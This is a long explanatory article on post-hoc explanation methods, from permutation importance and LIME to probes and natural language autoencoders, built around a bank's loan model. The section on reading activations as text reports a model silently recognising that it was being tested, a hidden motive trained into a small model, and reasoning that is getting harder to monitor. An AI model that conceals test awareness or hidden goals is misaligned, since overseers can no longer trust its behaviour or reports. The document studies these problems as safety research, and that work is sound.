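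The ruling therefore permits black boxes, but its standard affects both kinds of model. A lasso formula with 55,038 coefficients would fail it, even though the formula is the model. The bank could meet it with its original formula by stating in two sentences that the applicant scored 46 and needed 50, and that paying off 2,000 euros of debt would have closed the gap. Rudin doubts that statements like the second are enough for black boxes, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision differs from person to person. Because of the word "actually", a bank with a black box can satisfy the Court only if its post-hoc explanation is true to what the model did with the applicant's data.

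## The kinds of post-hoc method and how they are sorted

If the bank replaces its formula with a neural network, several people will want explanations, and no single method will suit them all. A rejected applicant wants to know about one score and would probably prefer a written explanation to a plot. An auditor looking for discrimination asks about the whole model and may have access to its weights, while a journalist could at best submit made-up applications and see the scores.

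Post-hoc methods can therefore be sorted fairly well by what they explain (one prediction or the whole model), what they need access to (the model's internals or only its inputs and outputs), and what they return (a number for each feature, a plot, an example, a simpler model or text).

| Method | Explains | Needs | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | one prediction | outputs | a small surrogate model, usually read as a number per feature |
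| SHAP | one prediction (averages describe the whole model) | outputs; some faster versions use internals | a number per feature |
| Permutation importance | whole model | outputs and true labels | a number per feature |
| Leave one feature out | whole model | true labels and retraining | a number per feature |
| Partial dependence | whole model | outputs | a curve per feature |
| Individual conditional expectation | one prediction per curve | outputs | a curve per record |
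| M-plot | whole model | outputs | a curve per feature |
| Accumulated local effects | whole model | outputs | a curve per feature |
| Global surrogate | whole model | outputs | a readable model |
| Counterfactual explanation | one prediction | outputs | an example with a different result |
| Integrated gradients | one prediction | gradients | a number per feature |
| Probe | activity on one input | internal activity and labels | the probability of a chosen property |
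| Single neurons | activity on one input, or a neuron's general role | internal activity | a description of each neuron |
| Sparse autoencoder | activity on one input | internal activity | a short list of active features |
| Logit lens, Jacobian lens | activity on one input | internal activity and weights | a list of words |
| LatentQA, activation oracles | activity on one input | internal activity | answers to questions |
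| Natural language autoencoder | activity on one input | internal activity | a text |

Methods with the same entry in the last column can still give different results, because they measure different things. Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts without a feature's information. SHAP measures how far a feature moved one prediction from the average, whether or not that prediction was correct.

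### A recipe that works on any model

Most methods that need only a model's outputs follow the same four steps, which *Methods Overview* summarises as sample, intervene, predict and aggregate. The analyst takes some records, changes them, collects the model's predictions for them, and combines the predictions into a number or a curve. The methods differ mainly in what they change and how they combine the predictions.

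The recipe does not depend on the kind of model. The bank could replace its network with boosted trees and keep the same plots, or keep the network and use different plots. With readable models, however, switching from a linear formula to a rule list changes how people have to read the model.

The drawback is that the changed records do not describe real applicants. The model still scores them, but training may have done little to make those scores sensible.

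### Permutation importance

To measure how much a model relies on a feature, an analyst can shuffle that feature's column among the records and see how much the predictions deteriorate. The importance of feature $j$ is

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(y_i,\hat f(\tilde x_i)\big)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(y_i,\hat f(x_i)\big),$$

where $L$ is a measure of error, $\hat f$ is the model, and $\tilde x_i$ is record $i$ with its value of feature $j$ replaced by one from the shuffled column. The ratio of the two errors can be more useful for comparing different models. Leo Breiman introduced the method for random forests in 2001, and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici later extended it to any model, according to the online guide *Feature Importance*.

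For a linear model, permutation importance can be worked out by hand. The least-squares loan model has coefficients of 4 for income, −1.5 for debt and 0.6 for years in the job, with each feature measured in standard deviations. Shuffling a feature with coefficient $\beta$ replaces a borrower's value $x$ with an unrelated value $x'$, which moves the prediction by $\beta(x'-x)$. The average of $(x'-x)^2$ is twice the variance, or 2, so the mean squared error grows by $2\beta^2$ on average, giving importances of 32, 4.5 and 0.72. Income is about seven times as important as debt by this measure, though its coefficient is less than three times as large in absolute value.

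The numbers have no sign, so the bank could not learn from them that debt lowers the score. They also vary from one shuffle to the next, so analysts usually average several. They depend too on whether the shuffled records are the training records or new ones. If a model has memorised noise in a useless feature, shuffling that feature makes its predictions less accurate on the training records but hardly affects their accuracy on new ones.

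Correlated features cause more trouble. Suppose the bank's file contains two identical income columns and the model has a coefficient of 2 for each. Its predictions are the same as before, but shuffling either column adds only 8 to the error, a quarter of the original 32, so an analyst could easily conclude that income matters much less in this model.

Shuffling can also produce records that make no sense. The textbook chapter *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features* gives an example from bicycle rental data, in which shuffling the weekday turns one record into a Wednesday marked as a non-working day.

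One alternative is to leave the feature out, retrain the model and compare the errors. This avoids impossible records, but it measures what training can achieve without the feature. For either of the identical income columns, the difference in error would be zero because the other column replaces it perfectly. This method also requires a new model for every feature, whereas permutation importance requires no retraining, as *Introduction to Feature Importance* points out.

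### Curves, and what correlation does to them

A partial dependence plot shows the direction and shape of a feature's effect. For each value $v$ on a grid, the analyst gives every record that value and averages the predictions:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f(v,x_{i,-j}),$$

where $x_{i,-j}$ stands for record $i$'s other features. An average can hide opposite effects. If an extra year in the job adds 3 points for half the applicants and subtracts 3 for the rest, the curve is flat. Individual conditional expectation curves, one for each record, reveal such differences because they leave out the averaging.

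Correlated features are difficult for partial dependence plots to handle. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, gives the example of a model that predicts house prices from living area and number of rooms. To calculate the value at 30 square metres, a partial dependence plot assigns that area to every house, including those with ten rooms.

Molnar and colleagues (2020) give a simulated case in which partial dependence clearly misdescribes the data. The first feature $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1, the second feature $x_2$ lies between 0 and $1-x_1$, and the model predicts $e^{x_1+x_2}$. The two features never add up to more than 1, so no real record can have a prediction above $e$, about 2.72. But partial dependence combines high values of $x_1$ with values of $x_2$ from the whole dataset, so its curve reaches about 3.58 at $x_1=1$.

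One fix is the M-plot, which averages only over records that already have roughly the value being plotted, such as houses between 28 and 32 square metres. However, M-plots mix up the effects of correlated features. Even if a model's predicted prices depend only on the number of rooms, an M-plot for living area still rises, because larger houses have more rooms.

Accumulated local effects (ALE), a method by Apley and Zhu, also uses only nearby records, but it averages differences between predictions. For houses of about 30 square metres, it takes the predicted price at 31 square metres minus the price at 29, leaving the number of rooms unchanged. If the model ignores living area, that difference is zero. To get a curve, the method divides the feature's range into intervals with boundaries $z_0,z_1,\dots$ and adds up the average differences:

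$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(x)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in N_k}\Big[\hat f(z_k,x_{i,-j})-\hat f(z_{k-1},x_{i,-j})\Big]-c.$$

Here $N_k$ is the set of $n_k$ records in interval $k$, $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$, and the constant $c$ makes the curve's average over the data zero. Suppose the bank finds that moving borrowers from the bottom to the top of an income band adds an average of 9 points in the 30,000–40,000 band and 6 in the 40,000–50,000 band. The curve then rises by 9 + 6 = 15 points between 30,000 and 50,000.

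In Molnar's test of partial dependence and ALE, a model adds two strongly correlated features, except that it always predicts 2 when $x_1>0.7$ and $x_2<0.3$. No records lie in that region. If $x_2$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the partial dependence curve jumps from 1.20 to about 1.55 at $x_1=0.7$, entirely because of predictions for records that don't exist, while the ALE curve stays straight.

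ALE also needs less computation, with two predictions per record compared with 20 for a partial dependence plot with 20 grid points. But each interval uses different records, so with strongly correlated features the curve does not show what would happen to one applicant whose income rose from 20,000 to 100,000. Too many intervals make the curve jagged, and too few hide real changes. Categories such as occupation have no natural order, so the analyst has to invent one. Molnar advises drawing both plots, using the simpler partial dependence plot if they agree and trusting ALE if they don't.

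That advice suits someone who wants to know how the model treats the kind of people in the data. The bank, however, is worried about newcomers who have no guarantor. Suppose its network uses a guarantor feature. To plot the point for one year in the job, partial dependence gives all 10,000 past borrowers a tenure of one year. Since 8,500 of them had no guarantor, 85% of the average comes from a combination that the records lack. ALE would use only the real newcomers, all of whom had guarantors, so it would not show how the network treats newcomers without one. The bank should deliberately examine the empty region by plotting individual curves for applicants without guarantors, which show the scores the network gives them.

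### Global surrogates

The bank could train a readable model to imitate the network instead of plotting features one by one. The analyst collects the network's predictions for a set of applicants, then uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a small decision tree or an additive model, for example, to those predictions instead of the real outcomes. People also call this distillation.

The usual measure of fit is the share of variance in the black box's predictions that the surrogate $g$ reproduces:

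$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\big(\hat f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i\big(\hat f(x_i)-\bar f\big)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the average prediction. A value of 1 means perfect imitation on these records. A value of 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always predicting the average. For yes-or-no decisions, analysts can instead count how often the two models agree.

A high $R^2$ can hide large errors for a few people. If the network's scores have a standard deviation of 10 and $R^2$ is 0.95, the average squared gap between the models is 5. The gap could be about 2 points for everybody, or it could be zero for 98% of applicants and nearly 16 points for the other 2%, who might all be newcomers. The bank should therefore measure the fit separately for each group it cares about.

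Even a good imitation may work differently from the original. For example, a tree that uses age could closely match a network that uses years since the first job. An auditor reading the tree would then accuse the bank of using age, which its network never receives.

The surrogate's form also affects how well people can use it. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) found that trees tended to imitate black boxes more accurately than additive models did, but machine-learning practitioners made better use of the additive explanations. If a surrogate fits almost perfectly, the bank has little reason to keep the black box. It could make its decisions with the surrogate instead, which would remove any doubt about whether the explanation is accurate.

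### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant what change to the application would have led to approval. The applicant would have little use for a curve averaged over thousands of other people. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this method, partly as a way for companies to explain decisions without disclosing their models.

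The method looks for an altered application $x'$ that is close to the real one, $x$, but gets the desired score $y'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\big(\hat f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x'),\qquad d(x,x')=\sum_j\frac{|x_j-x'_j|}{\mathrm{MAD}_j}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ grows until the score is close enough to the target. $\mathrm{MAD}_j$ is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of feature $j$ from its median. Dividing by it makes features in different units, such as euros and years, comparable. As in the lasso, absolute values favour solutions that change few features.

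Take the applicant who is 4 points short under the bank's original formula, which can stand in for the network here. If the median absolute deviations are 12,000 for income, 8,000 for debt and four years for tenure, the cheapest single changes are:

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| earn 4,000 more | 0.33 |
| owe 2,000 less | 0.25 |
| spend 16 more months in the job | 0.33 |

Paying off 2,000 of debt is the nearest solution, even when combinations of changes are considered. If the median absolute deviation of debt were 3,000, paying off that amount would have a distance of 0.67, and a higher income and a longer time in the job would tie for nearest. All three statements are true of the model. Which one the applicant hears depends on the distance measure, so the bank could offer several and let the applicant choose.

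*Methods Overview* rates counterfactuals above LIME and SHAP for justifying individual decisions, because counterfactuals use the model's actual predictions while LIME and SHAP add an estimation step. Anyone can verify a counterfactual by entering the altered application into the model and checking the score, which is an advantage when an applicant takes the bank to court.

But a counterfactual can be true of the model and still be bad advice. If the network has learned from the guaranteed loans that short tenure goes with repayment, the nearest counterfactual might be that the applicant would have been approved after less time in the job. The bank could use this as a sign of a fault, but the applicant couldn't act on it. Developers can forbid changes to features such as age and past employment, but the remaining changes still may not make the applicant more likely to repay. With images,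 the search often fails because the nearest picture with a different label may look identical to the original to a person.

### Integrated gradients

For neural networks, a method can also use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes by a tiny amount. Software can compute all of a network's gradients in one backward pass. Gradients can mislead when read on their own. For example, if scores are capped at 100, an applicant who would otherwise score well above 100 has a gradient of zero for every feature, which wrongly suggests that no feature contributed to the score.

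Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), avoids this by starting from a baseline $x^0$, such as an average applicant or a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x)=(x_j-x^0_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x^0+\alpha(x-x^0)\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha.$$

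The attributions sum to the difference between the two outputs, $\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j(x)=F(x)-F(x^0)$, a property called completeness. This holds because the change in output at each small step along the line is divided among the features. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over some 20 to 300 steps, so the match is approximate.

Suppose the network's score relative to the average applicant's is $F=4x_1+2x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is years in the job, both in standard deviations from the mean. An applicant with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$ scores 8, and the average applicant scores 0. The gradients at the applicant's position are 8 for income and 2 for years. Multiplying them by the feature values gives 8 and 4, which add up to 12, more than the applicant's score of 8. Along the line from the average applicant to this one, the gradient for income rises from 4 to 8,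 with a mean of 6, and the gradient for years rises from 0 to 2, with a mean of 1. Multiplying these means by the feature values gives attributions of 6 for income and 2 for years, which add up to 8.

Completeness does not make this the only reasonable division. A baseline with average income and years one standard deviation above average also has a score of 0, but the attributions become 7 and 1. Both divisions are complete, and they differ only because the analyst chose a different baseline. In images, a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even where the black color identifies the object.

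### Reading a network's internal activity

Integrated gradients uses a network's internals, but it explains the output in terms of the input features. Other methods describe what happens between input and output. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these numbers represent and how the network's parts combine to produce its behaviour.

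Work in this field is post hoc under the three-way division, because researchers study an already trained network that wasn't designed to be interpretable. *Methods Overview* also classifies the analysis of a network's learned features as a model-specific post-hoc method. The sparse language models by Gao and colleagues are an exception, because those researchers changed the training to make the circuits readable. Researchers in this field seldom call their work post hoc, perhaps because they associate the term with methods like LIME that imitate a model's outputs, while they want to find the computation itself.

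A post-hoc explanation is separate from the network it describes, so it can be wrong. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

A probe is a small model that predicts a property of the input from the activations. To build one for harmful requests, researchers run labelled examples through the network, record the activation $h$ of a chosen layer for each, and fit a logistic regression,

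$$\hat p=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If $\hat p$ is accurate on new examples, the layer contains information about harmfulness, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activation along the direction $w$ and seeing whether the output changes as expected. A probe also requires labels, so it can only find properties that someone thought to look for.

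Sparse autoencoders turn activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They need no labels, but a person or another model has to interpret the features.

Researchers adopted these tools because single neurons seemed unreadable. One famous neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata disputes this for InceptionV1, the image network that supplied much of the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models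 with up to trillions of parameters.

If that is right, researchers could often skip the autoencoder and study neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report some support for this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons in open language models by the texts that activated them and by their effect on the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. A monitor for a known danger should therefore probably still use a trained probe, but neurons are an attractive option when there are no labels.

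### Turning activity into text

The logit lens is the simplest way to get words out of a language model's activations. The model's last step normally turns the final activation into scores for the next word, and the logit lens applies that step to an activation from an earlier layer. The Jacobian lens, a newer variant, averages Jacobians over many positions in text. A Jacobian is a table of how the later computation responds to small changes in an activation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add so much noise that they spoil the average. Their version groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

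A list of words describes an activation only crudely, so other researchers train language models to describe activations in sentences. *LatentQA* trains a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers, so that people can then ask it open-ended questions about activations. Later researchers call such decoders activation oracles. To train one, researchers need activations for which they already know the right answers.

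Natural language autoencoders remove that requirement. In the version by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one copy of a language model turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and a second copy tries to reconstruct $h$ from $z$ alone. Training minimises the average reconstruction error,

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2,$$

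where $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. The idea is that a text from which the second copy can recover the activation must contain much of the same information. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. It reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variance was still missing from the reconstructions.

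This objective does not reward a text for being readable, or even for meaning what it appears to mean, so the two copies could in theory develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of text, then penalising the first copy for drifting too far from its starting point.

They also tested whether the descriptions correspond to something the model uses. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The team edited the description to mention a mouse and related rhymes, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the new second line ended in "mouse" or "house". This is decent causal evidence that the model was using a representation of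 the rabbit, despite the failed attempts and some clumsy lines among the successes.

In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept mentioning a user whose native language was not English, which prompted the team to look for the cause. They found training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

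Anthropic mainly wants to find things that a model represents but doesn't write down. According to its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), in one test of destructive behaviour during coding, the descriptions contained signs in 16% of cases that Claude had recognised the test, although its written output never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on a common programming benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. Nobody can check whether these percentages are correct, but they are higher on tests than in real conversations, as one would expect, and making the tests more realistic lowered the figure.

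In a separate experiment, an automated auditor tried to discover the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a small Claude model. It succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them. That is a large improvement, but an auditor that fails at least 85% of the time can't certify that a model has no hidden motive.

The descriptions also contain inventions, such as the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually concern details while the general theme is right, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. An invented motive is much harder to catch than an invented quotation, which people can check against the text. Computation is another obstacle, because the method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation. Describing each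 token of a 10,000-token conversation would take millions of tokens.

These methods have nonetheless become more important to AI companies, partly because reading a model's written reasoning, which developers have relied on to notice bad behaviour, is becoming less effective. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

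Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work. That has proved difficult, and by December 2026 the team had moved most of its effort to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Translating a network's activity into text is proving easier, and Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

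## LIME: explaining one prediction with a simple local model

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is the best-known way to explain a single prediction without seeing inside the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). By January 2025, 21,343 papers had cited that paper, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

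LIME is a local version of the global surrogate. A small linear model usually can't approximate a neural network everywhere, but it may be accurate enough near a single input, much as a straight line can follow a short stretch of a curve.

### From one input to a short formula

The original version has six steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a film review. A list of ones and zeros records which parts are present, so the original input is all ones.
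2. Make altered copies by switching off parts at random.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Use the lasso to choose a few parts, at most $K$.
6. Fit a linear model to those parts by weighted least squares. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The parts can differ from the features the black box uses. For example, a text classifier may use embeddings while the explanation is about words. The lasso shrinks the coefficients it keeps, and the separate fit in the last step avoids this.

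Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),$$

where $x$ is the input, $f$ is the black box and $G$ is a class of simple models. The first term measures how badly a simple model $g$ imitates the black box near $x$:

$$\mathcal L(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

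Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is its list of ones and zeros, and $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. The second term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity. For linear models it is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ parts and infinite otherwise.

Finding the exact minimum would mean trying every set of $K$ parts. A review with 50 different words has almost 16 million sets of six, so the lasso serves as a shortcut. According to its documentation, the LIME package instead defaults to adding parts one at a time if the user wants six or fewer, and otherwise to keeping those with the largest weights. The final fit is a ridge regression by default.

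### Four scores and three explanations

Suppose the bank's network estimates the probability of repayment from income and debt alone, and gives an applicant 0.80. The analyst switches a feature off by replacing its value with the feature's average. Two features have only four on/off combinations, so this example needs no random sampling.

| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| average | average | 0.30 |
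| applicant's | average | 0.50 |
| average | applicant's | 0.40 |
| applicant's | applicant's | 0.80 |

No linear model fits all four scores exactly, because the applicant's income adds 0.20 when debt is average but 0.40 when debt is the applicant's own. If all four rows have equal weight, the best-fitting coefficient for income is the average, 0.30. Debt adds 0.10 or 0.30, so its coefficient is 0.20. The fitted model has an intercept of 0.25 and gives the applicant a score of 0.75, which is 0.05 too low.

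LIME would give the more distant rows less weight. If each switched-off feature multiplies a row's weight by $q$, the coefficients are

$$w_{\text{income}}=0.40-0.20\,\frac{q}{1+q},\qquad w_{\text{debt}}=0.30-0.20\,\frac{q}{1+q}.$$

| Weights (both the applicant's, one, neither) | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| ever narrower | approaches 0.40 | approaches 0.30 |

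In the narrowest neighbourhood, each coefficient is the drop in the score when that feature alone is set to its average. Every row of this table uses the same network, applicant and four scores, but changing the width of the neighbourhood moves income's contribution from 0.30 to 0.40.

### Tables, text and images

The kind of data determines what a part is and how to switch it off.

| | Tables | Text | Images |
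|---|---|---|---|
| Part | a range of one feature | a word | a superpixel (a patch of similar neighbouring pixels) |
| Switched off | a value from another range | the word deleted | the patch painted grey |
| Distance | based on how many features left their range | cosine distance, based on shared words | straight-line distance |

For tables, the software divides each feature into four ranges with equal numbers of records, instead of using average values as the loan example did. For each copy, it picks one of the four ranges at random for every feature and draws a value from that range. A feature counts as switched on if its value falls in the same range as the applicant's. The explanation might be that an income between 30,000 and 41,000 euros raised the score.

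Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what these default settings produce when the number of copies is large. Their results are partly reassuring, because if the black box is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and features the model ignores get a coefficient of zero.

But the explanation depends only on which ranges the applicant falls into, so two applicants in all the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if their scores differ. If a range ends at 41,000, applicants who earn 40,900 and 41,100 may get completely different explanations. Garreau and von Luxburg also found misleading artefacts when the black box was a decision tree. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) and *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) derive similar formulas for words and superpixels.

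A poor choice of parts can make a good explanation impossible. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The colour is spread over the whole picture, so switching patches on and off can't show that the model relies on it.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on interpretable models that used at most ten words from each product review, so that they knew which words mattered. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words.

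"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also examines a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back from training. LIME's explanations listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. A second version, trained without many of these words, scored lower on the posts (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%).

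The worse of the two classifiers scored higher on held-out posts. Online workers with no training in machine learning were good at identifying the better one from explanations of six posts or fewer. In another experiment, workers spent about 11 minutes in total deleting suspicious words over three rounds, and the retrained classifiers did much better on the websites.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image.

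The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. They saw ten photographs with the model's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the model misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the superpixels behind each prediction, and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

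| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large effect, but the design favoured LIME. The model had one crude flaw that was easy to show by highlighting part of an image, and nearly half of the students had already suspected it. No control group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. The students saw only a bad model, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would also have lowered trust in a good one. The newsgroup experiment is better evidence on that point, because people had to choose between a better and a worse classifier.

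### Different explanations from repeated runs

Each run of LIME draws new copies at random, so two runs on the same prediction give somewhat different coefficients. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that fixing the random seed, the number that determines the draws, prevents this. A fixed seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate, since another seed would have produced a different explanation.

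A common measure of the problem is the rank correlation between runs, which is 1 when two runs put the parts in the same order of importance. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages it over all pairs of runs for images of documents. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measures it on census records, with a random forest that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. LIME explained the predictions for 120 people five times each, using 5,000 copies per explanation. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944, and the top three features were usually the same. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also uses sampling, reached 0.997, though the two methods did not have equal amounts of computation.

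Patel found that the noise could hide real effects, even with a correlation of 0.944. Patel gave the forest ages rounded to coarse bands instead of exact ages. For four of the six ways of rounding, LIME's coefficient for age changed no more than it did when Patel reran LIME on the exact ages. Anyone who compares two single LIME explanations could therefore mistake noise for a difference between applicants.

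Patel's figures for the fit are more worrying. The median $R^2$ of the local linear models was 0.545, so a typical one reproduced little more than half of the weighted variance in the forest's outputs. The median rose to about 0.62 with the software's default ranges, which Patel turned off for the main comparison. More copies would reduce the noise but would not make the forest any more linear. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gets a closer fit on two small datasets by using a non-linear model instead, which gives up some of the simplicity that made LIME attractive.

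Random noise typically shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes about four times as many queries. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes several fixes, including DLIME, which uses no random copies. DLIME groups real records into clusters and fits the local model to those, so every run gives the same result. This requires a suitable dataset, which an outsider may not have.

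### Copies unlike any real input

For tabular data, LIME changes each feature separately. *Regional Explanations* (2026) warns that ignoring the connections between features can make explanations inconsistent. In the bank's case, some copies would describe newcomers without a guarantor, the group missing from the loan records. LIME would fit the local model to the network's scores for these copies as if they were as reliable as the rest.

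LIME perturbs text by deleting words, which soon produces fragments such as "movie bad". *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model fill the gaps, and the model must leave the remaining words unchanged. Half of the new sentences are meant to keep the classifier's original prediction, and half to push it towards a different one. The method needs only 20 sentences per explanation.

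Mihaila and colleagues took 50 sentences from each of three datasets and compared the explanations with the words that human annotators had marked as important. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Method | Sentiment | Toxic language | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

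Ordinary LIME did considerably worse than chance on two of the datasets. This is plausible for grammar, because deleting words from an ungrammatical sentence rarely corrects it. LIME-LLM's improvement doesn't prove that its explanations describe the classifier more accurately, because the classifier may rely on words that no annotator would mark. The language model also chooses replacements that it predicts will change the answer, so its own interpretation of the sentence can affect the explanation.

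For images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compares ordinary LIME with two variants that fill the hidden patches with realistic content. The realistic content did not make the explanations more stable. Over ten runs on each of 100 images, agreement between the rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.889 for ordinary LIME and 0.852 and 0.723 for the two variants.

Chatbots and other models that generate text pose further problems for LIME. A small change to the prompt can produce an entirely different answer, which is hard to compare with the first, and every altered prompt is another query to pay for. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to include or remove whole sentences, because removing single tokens breaks the syntax.

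*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries the closed model only once. A smaller open model then calculates how probable that answer would be after each change to the prompt, and LIME explains those probabilities. Picov and Goru tested this on 50 quiz questions in which they had labelled the five most influential words. Their method had an average AUC of 0.56, compared with 0.43 for an earlier method that queried the closed model for every changed prompt.

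Picov and Goru's evidence doesn't support their conclusion that language models can be explained faithfully without repeatedly querying the closed model. The probabilities come from the smaller model, which may favour the same answer for different reasons. The labels record which words people considered influential, and these may not be the words that influenced the closed model.

### How wide is "local"?

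The width of the neighbourhood is the hardest setting to justify. For tables, *Beyond Linear Surrogates* gives the default as $0.75\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features. In the software's formula, as Garreau and von Luxburg give it, a copy with $k$ features outside the applicant's ranges has the weight $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where $\nu$ is the width. With the default width, a copy with every feature outside those ranges has a weight of $\exp(-1/1.125)\approx 0.41$, whatever the number of features, compared with 1 for the original. Such copies still have considerable influence on an explanation that is supposed to be local.

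Changing the width can even reduce an important feature's coefficient to almost zero. In *Explaining the Explainer*, the first theoretical analysis of LIME, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a slightly simplified version of the method, using the function $f(x)=10x_1-10x_2$ with eight further features that had no effect. With a width of 1, LIME gave the two relevant features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although both matter equally. With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was practically zero.

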